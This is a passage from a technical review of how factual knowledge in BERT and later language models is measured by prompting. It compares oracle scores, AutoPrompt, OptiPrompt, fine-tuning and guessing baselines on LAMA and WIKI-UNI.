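The weighted ensemble accounts for 11.6 points of BERT-large's 23.8-point gap, and the other 12.2 can be gained only with the answer key. Under the stricter average, the gap is 16.5 points, with 5.0 from the ensemble and 11.5 from the answer key.

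So the ensemble loses more than half its gain when common objects no longer count extra. Jiang and colleagues point out that training the weights on every fact favors the ordinary measure, since a common object appears in many training facts. Choosing a single prompt has the same bias. For BERT-base, the chosen prompts raised P@1 by 0.5 points over the defaults but lowered the stricter score by 1.5 points.

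The ensemble's gain does hold on the harder version of LAMA, from which Poerner and colleagues removed facts that a model could guess from the name. BERT-large rose from 24.2 to 34.5 on it. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that their method retrieves knowledge a model cannot infer from names. That is fair, but removing those facts doesn't stop a model from guessing common answers.

The 12.2 points that need the answer key also partly reflect how hard it is to choose among conflicting answers. A better way of combining prompts might recover some of those points, and Jiang and colleagues read the difference as room for improvement. But more prompts don't always help a user. Plain averaging was most accurate with two or three mined prompts, or five paraphrased ones, and adding more sometimes lowered accuracy.

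In a side experiment, they edited the prompts by masking one word at a time and filling in the word BERT rated most probable, given the training facts. After the edits, at least one prompt produced the right answer for more facts, so the oracle score rose from 47.9 to 50.8. The weighted ensemble was no better at selecting those answers, and its score fell from 38.1 to 37.5.

### Why guesses add up

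For a relation with $T$ prompts, the oracle score is

$$O_r = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \max_{1 \le i \le T} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i(x) = y\big),$$

where $\hat{y}_i(x)$ is the model's answer to prompt $i$. The maximum is 1 if any prompt succeeds. A new prompt can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, so the score can only stay level or rise as the set grows, however bad the new prompts are.

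Suppose a model has no information about a fact and each prompt has a one in ten chance of producing the right word. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten prompts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. With 40 prompts it is 98.5%. Real prompts are far from independent, because many lead the model to the same wrong answer, so the score rises more slowly. But prompts that favor different answers will still cover more facts together than any one does alone. If BERT answered "Y tirthankara X" with the same religion for every name, that prompt would be useless to a user, but oracle scoring would still count the fact as known for every follower of that religion in the test.

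Without some limit on what counts as a prompt, the score can rise too high to be useful. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for short strings to put in front of Wikipedia text. With ten tokens or fewer, they could make the correct next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time, and they could do the same for some of the tokens the model had ranked least likely. An oracle score therefore means little unless the tester fixes the prompts without looking at the test answers, as Jiang and colleagues did.

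### Five prompts that ignore the subject

LAMA's answers are unevenly distributed, so we can calculate how high pure guessing could score. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao and colleagues found that the most common object in a relation covers 22.04% of its facts on average, the top three cover 39.37%, and the top five cover 48.03%.

If each relation had five prompts, and each prompt always produced a different one of those five objects regardless of the subject, the best prompt would score 22.04 alone. Together, the five would score 48.03 on the oracle measure, because one of their fixed answers is the listed object for 48.03% of the facts. That is higher than the score of BERT-large's weighted ensemble and only eight points below its oracle score, even though the prompts carry no information about any particular fact.

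Prompts that always give the same answer score much lower under the stricter average, which weights each distinct object equally. If a relation has $n$ distinct objects, one fixed answer is right for one object and wrong for the rest, so it scores $1/n$. Averaged over relations, this gives the 2.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for always naming the most common object. Five fixed answers can score at most five times as much, or 11.0, far below BERT-large's 42.2.

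But LPAQA has up to 40 mined prompts per relation, so five is a low number to compare it with. LAMA has about 151 distinct objects per relation on average, and 40 fixed answers would very probably cover more than 56.1% of the facts. On the stricter measure, at 2.2 points per answer, reaching 42.2 would take at least 19 or so different fixed answers per relation. LPAQA has enough prompts for that too.

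A high oracle score therefore doesn't by itself establish that a model has stored the facts. It has to be compared with the score from guessing, allowing as many guesses per fact as the model gets. The score of 22.0 from always giving the same answer is a fair baseline for a single prompt but far too low for an oracle.

BERT's prompts don't necessarily behave like the imaginary ones. BERT-large scores 25.7 on the stricter measure with the default prompts alone, so its answers clearly depend on the subject. The extra facts that the answer key brings in add 12.2 points to P@1 and almost as much, 11.5, to the stricter average, whereas five fixed answers score 48.03 on P@1 and at most 11.0 on the stricter average. The extra hits are therefore spread over many objects and unlikely to come mainly from a few very common answers. They could still include guesses that vary with the subject, such as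 Italian for someone with an Italian-sounding name.

Cao and colleagues also built a set of facts for the same 41 relations in which each object of a relation appears equally often. In this set, the five most common objects cover only 7.78% of the facts, so a high oracle score would be much harder to reach with a few fixed answers.

### Whether anyone has controlled for guessing

There seems to be no published guessing control for the LPAQA oracle, and later work with other prompts hasn't supplied a matched one either.

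Elazar and colleagues computed an oracle score for BERT-large with their ParaRel prompts and found that at least one prompt produced the right object for 65.7% of the facts, compared with 48.1% for the default prompts. The ParaRel oracle score is higher than LPAQA's 56.1% and uses far fewer prompts, about 8.6 per relation, but ParaRel's restricted choice of answers also makes guessing easier. Always choosing the most common object scores 23.2%, but this baseline gives the same answer to every paraphrase, so it has only one guess per fact, while BERT has eight or nine.

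Elazar and colleagues conclude from the remaining third of the facts that BERT has not stored a large part of T-REx. But BERT could have stored some of those facts and failed to produce them because no prompt suited them. An oracle score can overcount stored facts by including correct guesses, or undercount them because the set lacks the right wording, and we can't tell from the score which error is larger.

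Zhao and colleagues applied this method most extensively. For each of the 41 relations, they wrote five templates and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, for a total of 100. Alternative names for the subjects brought this to about 263 prompts per question. They started from the version of LAMA without the easily guessed names. In the table, "typical prompt" is the average over all templates, and "best template" is the highest-scoring one for each relation, chosen using the test facts.

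| Model | Typical prompt | Best template | Any-prompt oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, whole-word version | 13.6 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama3-8B, no examples | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama3-8B, four examples | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

The whole-word version of BERT was trained to fill in complete words instead of fragments. Zhao and colleagues treat the last column as an approximate upper limit on the facts a model contains, but they don't compare it with what 263 guesses would score. The scoring also gives Llama more chances to be correct, because a reply counts if it contains a listed answer anywhere, and without examples only 16% of Llama3-8B's replies were a single word.

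The last row is the best evidence that a high oracle score can reflect more than luck. When each prompt began with four solved examples of the same relation, a typical prompt scored 72.7, and picking it required no answer key. At least for this model, ordinary prompts can reach most of the oracle score. But examples can also show a model which kinds of answers are common, so the 72.7 isn't free of guessing either.

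Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, came closer to a control by applying the any-paraphrase rule to false facts as well as true ones. With the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, accepting a hit from any wording instead of testing one random wording raised the score on true facts from 34.43% to 54.78%. The score on false facts, which counts how often the model produced a specified wrong answer, rose from 1.32% to 3.30%. False hits grew faster in proportion, but they rose by only about two percentage points, compared with about twenty for true facts.

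This is reassuring but probably understates the effect of guessing. A model that has stored the true answer will seldom produce the false one, but guessing matters most for facts the model hasn't stored. The false facts also come from a different dataset, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

The any-paraphrase rule failed when Yin and colleagues used LLaMA2 to classify statements as correct or incorrect. The model labeled 44.16% of the true statements correct under at least one wording, but it did the same for 36.46% of the false ones. With only two possible answers, a few rewordings are enough to produce the desired one by chance.

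*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing control. It studies pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of a model's many sampled answers to it is right. For comparison, it uses a list of the $k$ most common answers to training questions about the same relation, and a question counts as solved if the right answer is on the list. Like the five imaginary prompts, the list is the same for every subject.

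On 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and works, the list overtook all four Google models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, as $k$ grew toward 1,000. The result depended on the relation. The list did better than the Gemini Flash model on athletes' positions, which had 52 distinct answers in the training data, but worse on the names of people's children, which had 9,608.

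Yona and colleagues then rescaled the model's coverage $C_{\text{model}}$ (the share of questions solved) by the coverage of the list:

$$\frac{C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{list}}}{1 - C_{\text{list}}}.$$

A result of 0 means the model did no better than the list, and 1 means it correctly answered every question the list missed. The formula gives $(56.1 - 48.03)/(100 - 48.03)$, or about 0.16, for BERT-large's oracle score and the five fixed answers. It gives 0.35 on the stricter average, with the maximum of 11.0 for the fixed answers. These values only illustrate the method, because nobody has reported how many different answers BERT gives to the LPAQA prompts for a typical fact. Forty prompts may produce only a few different answers, and a fair list would be no longer than that.

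As a direct control, a tester could hide the subject, record BERT's top answer to each LPAQA prompt, and count how many facts those answers cover. With at most 41 prompts for each of 41 relations, this would take fewer than 1,700 predictions. It would give the oracle score that the prompts reach without a subject, but it would miss guesses based on the subject's name.

Some recent work avoids the problem by requiring more than one success. Calderon and colleagues sample eight responses to each question and require more than half to be correct, so a single lucky answer doesn't count as knowledge. They record separately whether at least one response was right and whether all eight were.

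## Training a prompt on other facts of the same kind

Jiang and colleagues used training facts to choose among ready-made prompts, while two later methods, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, use them to build the prompt itself. AutoPrompt raises BERT-base's score on the T-REx facts from 31.1 with the default prompts to 42.2, and OptiPrompt raises it to 48.6. Both methods give one answer per fact without using the test answers, so the objection to the any-prompt oracle doesn't apply. But the prompt may pick up information about the test answers from the training facts, in which case part of the gain comes from new learning rather than recall.

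### AutoPrompt: a search for words

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a search program to choose five or seven "trigger" tokens to place between the subject and the blank. For each relation, they collected up to 1,000 facts from T-REx and Wikidata, none of them in the LAMA test. They ran the search on 80% of these facts and used the other 20% to pick the best prompt it found.

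BERT-base represents every token as a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding. For each trigger position, the program computes a gradient, which shows how to change the embedding there to make the correct answers more probable. The program can only use embeddings that belong to real tokens, so it scores every token in the vocabulary by how far its embedding points in that direction and keeps the $k$ best:

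$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\left[ e_w^{\top} \, \nabla \log P(y \mid x, t_r) \right].$$

Here $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, and $\nabla$ is the gradient at the position being changed. The score only estimates the effect of a swap, so the program then tries each candidate in the prompt on a separate batch of facts. It keeps the best one and repeats the process.

The resulting prompts are barely English. The search produced "X ediatric striker ice baseman defensive ___" for athletes' positions and "X m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___" for citizenship. Some of the words clearly fit the relation, but a reader couldn't predict which strings would work.

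Zhong and colleagues obtained the 42.2 by rescoring the five-trigger prompts. Shin and colleagues reported 43.3 with seven triggers and concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates had suggested.

### OptiPrompt: vectors in place of words

Zhong and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. Their method, OptiPrompt, puts free vectors into the prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimize

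$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r^{\text{train}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_r^{\text{train}}} \log P(y \mid x, t_r).$$

$D_r^{\text{train}}$ contains the training facts for relation $r$, and $t_r$ is now a template made of vectors. The loss falls as the correct objects become more probable. BERT's 110 million weights stay frozen, and a prompt of five vectors has only 3,840 adjustable numbers. Zhong and colleagues used facts from the AutoPrompt collection, with 800 per relation for training and 200 for development.

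The best version starts from LAMA's default prompts and replaces their words with trainable vectors. For citizenship, "X is ___ citizen" becomes the subject, a vector, the blank and a second vector. The vectors start as the embeddings of "is" and "citizen", and training adjusts them. The score on this relation rises from 0.0 to 47.1. Most of that rise doesn't need trained vectors, since the ordinary sentence "X is a citizen of ___" scores 41.5.

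The table shows BERT-base's results by type of relation. The last column leaves out the facts that Poerner and colleagues considered too easy to guess from the subject's name. The LPAQA row uses the best single prompt from the paraphrased set, which did better than the best mined prompt.

| Prompt | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All | Without easily guessed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
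| Default | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| LPAQA | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 | 38.4 |

The default prompts remain the best on the two one-to-one relations, "capital" and "capital of". Nearly all of OptiPrompt's drop comes from "capital of", where the score falls from 73.8 to 56.7. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that these are hard to find by training. "Capital of" also had only 310 facts in the AutoPrompt collection. Another reason may be that a capital is seldom the answer to more than one question, so fitting a prompt to the most common answers can't raise the score much.

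### What the training facts reveal about the test answers

To find out how much the training facts give away, Zhong and colleagues wrote two simple programs that don't use a language model at all. One always gives the most common object among the training facts for the relation, and it scores 17.3 on LAMA. (The similar program that scores 22.0 takes its common answers from the test itself.)

The other program, a Naive Bayes classifier, also looks at the words in the subject's name. If the name consists of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the program picks the object with the highest value of

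$$P(y \mid r) \prod_i P(y \mid w_i),$$

where each probability comes from counts in the training facts. It scores 24.6, only 6.5 points below BERT-base with the default prompts. For "member of" it gets 59.6% right, because it learns that organizations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA. For manufacturers it gets 62.0%, since the name of a BMW car usually contains "BMW".

AutoPrompt's results may reflect the same problem. Shin and colleagues also tested their prompts on held-out facts from their own collection, which follow the training facts' distribution more closely than LAMA does. AutoPrompt beat the default prompts by 19.2 points on these facts, compared with 12.2 on LAMA. If the prompts only made stored facts easier to recall, there would be no obvious reason for the gain to be larger on the held-out facts, though the default prompts may have suited those facts less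 well.

### Training a prompt for a network that knows nothing

Regularities in the training facts matter only if a prompt can exploit them. Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts can do so by training them for a network with BERT's design but random weights. This network had never processed any text, so every correct answer must come from the training facts.

On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 19.9 with the random network and 50.8 with the real BERT-base. With the random network, it mostly learned to produce each relation's most common answer. It learned more than that for "languages spoken", where it got 25.3% right on the full test and the most common answer accounted for only 7.3 of those points. The prompt led the network to answer "English" for some people and "French" for others, but Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the choice was random or based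 on the names.

A second control randomized only BERT's embeddings and kept its other weights. OptiPrompt then averaged about 20% across the 41 relations. It got 45.8% right for "member of", although the most common answer is correct for only 2.2% of those facts, so the prompt must have used words in the subjects' names.

Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 can underestimate or overestimate the share of facts that BERT recalls. BERT may also store some of the facts that the random network gets right, in which case the subtraction removes too much. It removes too little if a prompt exploits regularities better with a trained network. For example, BERT already represents Italian names differently from French ones, whereas a random network has no such information.

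The control is more useful for comparing models. With OptiPrompt, BERT-large scores 52.7 on the reduced test and BERT-base scores 50.8, but the random version of BERT-large scores slightly lower than the random version of BERT-base, 19.3 against 19.9. BERT-large's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from a better ability to learn from the training facts, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger model may store one or two percent more of the LAMA facts.

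Trained vectors can make a language model output much more than a common answer. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) fitted up to ten vectors to a single target and made a model output random strings of over 400 characters. OptiPrompt has less freedom because it must use the same prompt for every subject in a relation.

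### Prompts that give everyone the same answer

AutoPrompt often exploits common answers with the real BERT, even though it scored 0.0 with the random network. For the relation "position held", the search found the prompt "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", and BERT predicts "bishop" for every subject in the test.

With AutoPrompt's prompt, BERT answers "bishop" whatever the subject. That answer is right for about 27% of these facts, so the prompt scores 27.2 on the relation, compared with 8.0 for the default prompt. The prompt contains no information about who held which office, but a tester who looked only at the scores would conclude that it had more than tripled the number of offices BERT could recall.

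Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring the search from using proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training facts. This kept "bishop" out of the prompt, but the search found "consecrated" instead. They acknowledge that when the training facts are lopsided, their prompts often just make the most common answer more probable.

For six relations, the model gives the most common training answer more than 95% of the time when it is given AutoPrompt's prompt. Besides "bishop", these answers are "jazz" for genre, "midfielder" for position played, "politician" for occupation, "IBM" for employer and "piano" for instrument. The six relations account for about 3.5 of the 11.1 points that AutoPrompt gains over the default prompts, so nearly a third of its gain comes from prompts whose answers barely depend on the subject.

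Even a one-word edit can have some of this effect. The default prompt for "position held" is "X has the position of ___", and LPAQA adds "a" before the blank. BERT then predicts "bishop" for 50.9% of the subjects instead of 9.5%, and the score doubles from 8.0 to 16.1. The added word also makes the sentence better English, so some of the gain may be genuine.

### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA by whether the answer could have come from the training facts. They called a fact "easy" if at least one of three predictors got it right: the Naive Bayes program, a BERT with random weights, or a BERT with random embeddings, with both BERTs trained on the training facts. They called the rest "hard".

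| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the default prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Adding up OptiPrompt's gains relation by relation gives about 6,200 extra correct facts, of which about 4,200, or 68%, are easy ones that the training data could predict.

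A correct answer to a hard question doesn't prove that BERT recalled the fact, because the three predictors may have missed a pattern that a prompt can exploit using BERT's general knowledge. With OptiPrompt, BERT correctly answers that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, whereas it answers Copenhagen with AutoPrompt and London with LPAQA. BERT may have stored this fact, but Oslo would also be the obvious guess if it had only connected the name with Norway.

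Part of the gain on hard facts also comes from fixing bad default prompts. Citizenship alone, where the default prompt scores zero, accounts for about a seventh of the net gain.

The easy label also doesn't show that BERT lacks a fact. The default prompts, which use no training facts, already get 41.5% of the easy facts right. A model could store the easy fact that the capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo and also be able to guess it. The rule for labeling facts easy is also generous, because a fact qualifies if any of three predictors gets it right, much as an any-prompt oracle counts a fact if any prompt gets it right. The easy group therefore covers 31% of the test, more than any of the three predicts alone.

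*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) defines weights as containing no information about an answer if they would not have been predictably different had the answer been different. This definition avoids guessing which strategy a model used. To establish by this standard that BERT stored Hagerup's workplace, researchers would train it again on text that puts him in another city and see whether its answer changes. This is impractical for BERT and 34,039 facts, but researchers can do something similar with small models and invented facts.

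### Training the model instead of the prompt

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its gains are not elicitation gaps, but it raises the same question about what the training facts contribute. Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021), in *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, wrote the AutoPrompt training facts as sentences using LAMA's default prompts and trained BERT-base to fill in the objects. The model's score rose from 31.1 to 48.4, compared with 48.6 for OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues compared the two approaches on their reduced test, where fine-tuning all 110 million weights scored 51.9 and OptiPrompt, which adjusts only a few thousand numbers in the prompt, scored 50.8.

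Fine-tuning needs few facts. When fine-tuned on 50 facts per relation, BERT-base scored about 44, higher than AutoPrompt's score with up to 1,000. When fine-tuned on only ten, it scored about 24, lower than without any tuning.

After tuning, the wording of the prompt also stopped mattering. Fichtel and colleagues repeated the experiment with bare labels such as "X place of birth ___". BERT-base scored only 6.4 with these before tuning, but afterward it did as well as with full sentences. Different models also ended up with similar scores. RoBERTa rose from 24.7 to 48.6, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 4.7 to 45.6. Either the default prompts had failed to elicit most of what these models stored, or the training facts supplied much of what the models were missing.

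Fichtel and colleagues tested whether training on some relations improves results on others. They left out one relation at a time, trained on the other 40, and tested on the missing one. Some relations still improved, such as "subclass of", which rose from 30.7 to 48.2, compared with 67.3 when its own facts were included. But the average across all 41 left-out relations was only about 30.5, slightly below untuned BERT. The gain in the overall score therefore depends on training with facts of the same relation. Religion, for example, rose from 0.6 to 76.5 with its own training facts but only to 4.7 without them.

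Training facts from the same relation can teach a model at least two things: which answers are common, and what kind of answer is expected. Knowing what kind of answer is expected helps the model express facts it has stored. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that tuning helps BERT in this way by improving its understanding of the prompt, but they have no random-model control, and one of their best results is hard to explain that way. LAMA uses the same default prompt, "X is located in ___", for a place's continent, country, location and administrative region. After tuning on all relations, BERT gets 80.4% of the continents right, up from 25.4%, although the prompt doesn't specify a continent. BERT must have learned from the training facts which subjects to answer with a continent. Since the answer is usually Antarctica, BERT could get most of these questions right by learning which kinds of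 names go with Antarctica.

Without the continent facts, the score falls to 3.6. Training on "X is located in ___" probably taught the model to answer with cities and countries, because those were the answers in training.

### Invented facts with nothing to guess from

A cleaner experiment would use facts that a model can't guess from patterns. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran one with fictional countries and capitals in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the same 1,000 invented capitals. For one copy, they wrote the facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and for the other they used five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

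Both copies correctly completed "The capital of X is" for over 99% of the new facts tested. But given the prompt "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements got 0.0% right, while the copy trained on five forms got 97.7%. The earlier facts contained no information about the new capitals, so they must have helped the second copy recall what both had learned.

The earlier facts didn't have to be correct. When Jang and colleagues paired each country with another country's capital in the first stage, the model still got 63.9% of the new capitals right. With currencies instead of capitals, it got 90.0%.

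This shows that training on other facts can improve recall without supplying the answers. It doesn't show how much of OptiPrompt's gain comes from this effect, because Pythia learned each new fact from a single sentence pattern, while BERT learned its facts from varied text. The effect also depends on the model. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B could already answer about 60% of the questions in the unfamiliar form without earlier training on other forms.

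The experiment with wrong answers suggests a control for LAMA. A tester could shuffle the objects among a relation's subjects before training OptiPrompt. This would keep the common answers and their type but break any link between answers and particular subjects' names. Comparing the result with ordinary training would show how much the prompt learns from those links.

### Training current models to recall

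Recent work on larger models trains the weights by reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a question, a scorer marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Yang, Zang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026) applied this to three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. Another language model judged the answers by meaning.

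The table compares the original models with versions trained in two ways on the same questions. Supervised training shows the model the correct answers directly. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects.

| Model | Natural Questions: original | Supervised | Reinforcement | PopQA: original | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
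| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 | 23.5 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 36.9 | 21.1 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 34.1 | 17.0 | 22.1 | 22.3 |

On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning adds 13 to 16 points, while supervised training adds less than three at most and slightly lowers Llama's score. If common answers explained most of the gain from reinforcement learning, supervised training should have taught the models those answers too. But on PopQA, supervised training produces from about three quarters to nearly all of the gain that reinforcement learning does, so learned answer patterns remain a plausible explanation there.

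Yang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning brings out facts the models already contained. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions test question. Among questions where a model's most probable answer was wrong, training fixed about 52% of those whose right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 samples, but only 6–13% of those whose right answer had never appeared.

One would expect this pattern if training made weakly accessible facts easier to recall. But an answer that appears ten times in 128 samples can also be a popular guess, and training could make good guesses more frequent too. Removing duplicate facts doesn't rule this out, because different questions can share an answer. The main comparisons also include no equivalent of the random network.

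None of the three models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, where they started at 3.6–5.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since training has almost nothing to reinforce when a model rarely answers correctly. Another possible reason is that models of this size never stored most of these facts.

Scoring can also inflate such gains. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. Its score under exact matching rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5 to 63.6. Under a more lenient measure, in which another model extracts the answer from the reply and the scorer checks whether it contains a listed answer, the gain was 9.9 points, from 60.1 to 70.0. Most of the improvement under exact matching therefore came from learning to phrase answers as the scorer required.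 On Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, the gains were 12.2 points under exact matching and 4.2 under the lenient measure.

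## Prompts that score well because they favour common answers

Some of AutoPrompt's prompts lead BERT to give the same common answer, such as "bishop", for every subject. Cao and colleagues (2021) argue that LAMA's hand-written prompts work in much the same way. They think BERT's answers depend mostly on the prompt's wording and only slightly on the subject, and that a prompt scores higher when the answers it tends to produce happen to be common in the test. If they are right, most of the gain from better prompts is not evidence of stored facts.

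### A test with evenly spread answers

Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, in which no answer is more common than another. They kept LAMA's 41 relations, sampled new facts from Wikidata, and grouped each relation's facts by object. They dropped every object with fewer facts than the median and cut the larger groups down to the median. The test has about 70,000 facts. Giving the same answer for every fact in a relation can score 22.04 on LAMA but only 1.68 on WIKI-UNI.

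If BERT recalled facts, its answers should be spread much more evenly on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA. The table compares BERT-large's answers with the listed answers. The middle columns give the share of questions that the most frequent answers cover, averaged over relations.

| Test | Whose answers | Most frequent answer | Five most frequent | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Answer key | 22.04 | 48.03 | – |
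| LAMA | BERT-large | 31.09 | 57.93 | 30.36 |
| WIKI-UNI | Answer key | 1.68 | 7.78 | – |
| WIKI-UNI | BERT-large | 27.12 | 52.18 | 16.47 |

On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large's precision falls by almost half, from 30.36 to 16.47, but the distribution of its answers barely changes. In a typical relation, it still gives its most frequent answer to 27% of the questions, although no answer is right for more than about 2%. In more than half of the relations, its answer frequencies on the two tests correlate above 0.8. This holds for the hand-written prompts, the mined ones from Jiang and colleagues, and AutoPrompt's. RoBERTa-large behaves similarly, and its precision falls from 23.65 to 13.59.

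### Hiding the subject

To find out where the favored answers come from, Cao and colleagues replaced the subject with a second blank. "Steve Jobs was born in ___" becomes "___ was born in ___", and the model's probabilities for the last blank are called the prompt-only distribution. Nothing in the input identifies a person, so these probabilities reflect only the prompt and the model's general tendencies.

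The distribution a model predicts from the prompt alone can be very lopsided. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, report that BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% when LAMA's religion prompt has no subject. Cao and colleagues found that the prompt-only distribution also resembles the answers BERT gives when the prompt does have a subject, with a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the relations on WIKI-UNI. They call this "guided guessing".

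They then compared the prompt-only distribution with the answers in LAMA, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to answers that are common under $P$. Suppose a test on native languages has only two answers, with French right for 80% of people and Italian for 20%. A prompt that gives each language 50% when the subject is hidden has a divergence of $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19. A prompt that gives French 20% and Italian 80% has a divergence of about 0.83. If BERT ignored the subject and always gave the answer the prompt made more likely, it would score 80% with a prompt that made French more likely and 20% with one that made Italian more likely.

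On LAMA, prompts with a lower divergence score higher. The hand-written prompts have an average divergence of 12.27 and score 30.36. The mined prompts have 10.40 and score 39.49, and AutoPrompt's have 10.27 and score 40.36. Cao and colleagues conclude that researchers looking for better prompts have mostly found ones that fit LAMA's answers.

### Asking where someone was born to learn where they worked

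Some of the winning prompts don't even ask about the right relation.

| Relation | Prompt | P@1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | X is Y citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | X returned to Y | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| Work location | X used to work in Y | 11.01 | 19.07 |
| Work location | X was born in Y | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Instance of | X is a Y | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| Instance of | X is a small Y | 52.60 | 13.98 |

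A person can return to a country without being its citizen, and most people who move for work were born elsewhere. Yet the model identifies nearly four times as many workplaces with the prompt "X was born in Y" as with a prompt about work. This is good evidence that a prompt can score well without expressing the relation.

It is weaker evidence that the extra correct answers are common ones, because a prompt also has a high divergence if it leads the model to predict the wrong kind of word. In the two-language example, a prompt might leave 99% of the probability on words that aren't languages and split the remaining 1% between French and Italian in exactly the right proportions. Its divergence would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, far higher than that of the prompt that prefers Italian.

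LAMA's citizenship prompt calls for "Danish" when the expected answer is "Denmark", so much of the gain from "returned to" could come from prompting for a country. Similarly, "X used to work in ___" can end in "advertising" as easily as in "London". Cities made up at most 30% of BERT-large's answers to that prompt, judging by how much their share rose when Cao and colleagues added solved examples.

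"X was born in Y" may also work because birthplace and workplace are related. Someone born in Paris is more likely than most people to have worked there, so a model that recalls the birthplace will often name the workplace too. That answer would depend on a stored fact other than the one being tested.

### How much of the score the argument explains

BERT-large scores 16.47 on WIKI-UNI, nearly ten times what a fixed answer could score. The prompt is the same for every subject in a relation, so BERT must be getting information from the subject. "Guided guessing" is therefore a better description of many of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

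The uneven distribution of answers also can't explain the whole fall from 30.36. WIKI-UNI gives every object equal weight, as does the stricter average that Jiang and colleagues computed on LAMA. Using that average lowers BERT-large's score on LAMA's facts by only 6.6 points, whereas the drop on WIKI-UNI is 13.9. The rest probably comes from the choice of facts. LAMA's facts all have a matching Wikipedia passage, while WIKI-UNI's come straight from Wikidata, so BERT's training text may contain less about their subjects.

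The three average divergences fall in the expected order, but they can't establish how much of a prompt's gain comes from fitting the answers. A prompt that helped BERT recall facts by indicating the right kind of word would also lower the divergence.

WIKI-UNI's answers are evenly spread, so guessing common ones doesn't help a model. But a model can still guess from clues in the subject's name, for example by inferring from the name of a BMW car that BMW makes it.

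### Removing facts that the name gives away

Poerner and colleagues had dealt with names two years earlier, using two filters to turn LAMA into LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". One filter deletes a fact if the answer appears inside the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removes 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The other filter uses BERT's own associations with people's names. For Jean Marais, the program gives BERT the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___" and then the same sentence with "Marais". If French is among the top three answers to either, the program deletes the fact that Marais's native language is French. It uses similar sentences about cities and countries to filter facts about birthplace, place of death and nationality. The filter removes 58% of the native-language facts and 56% of the nationality facts.

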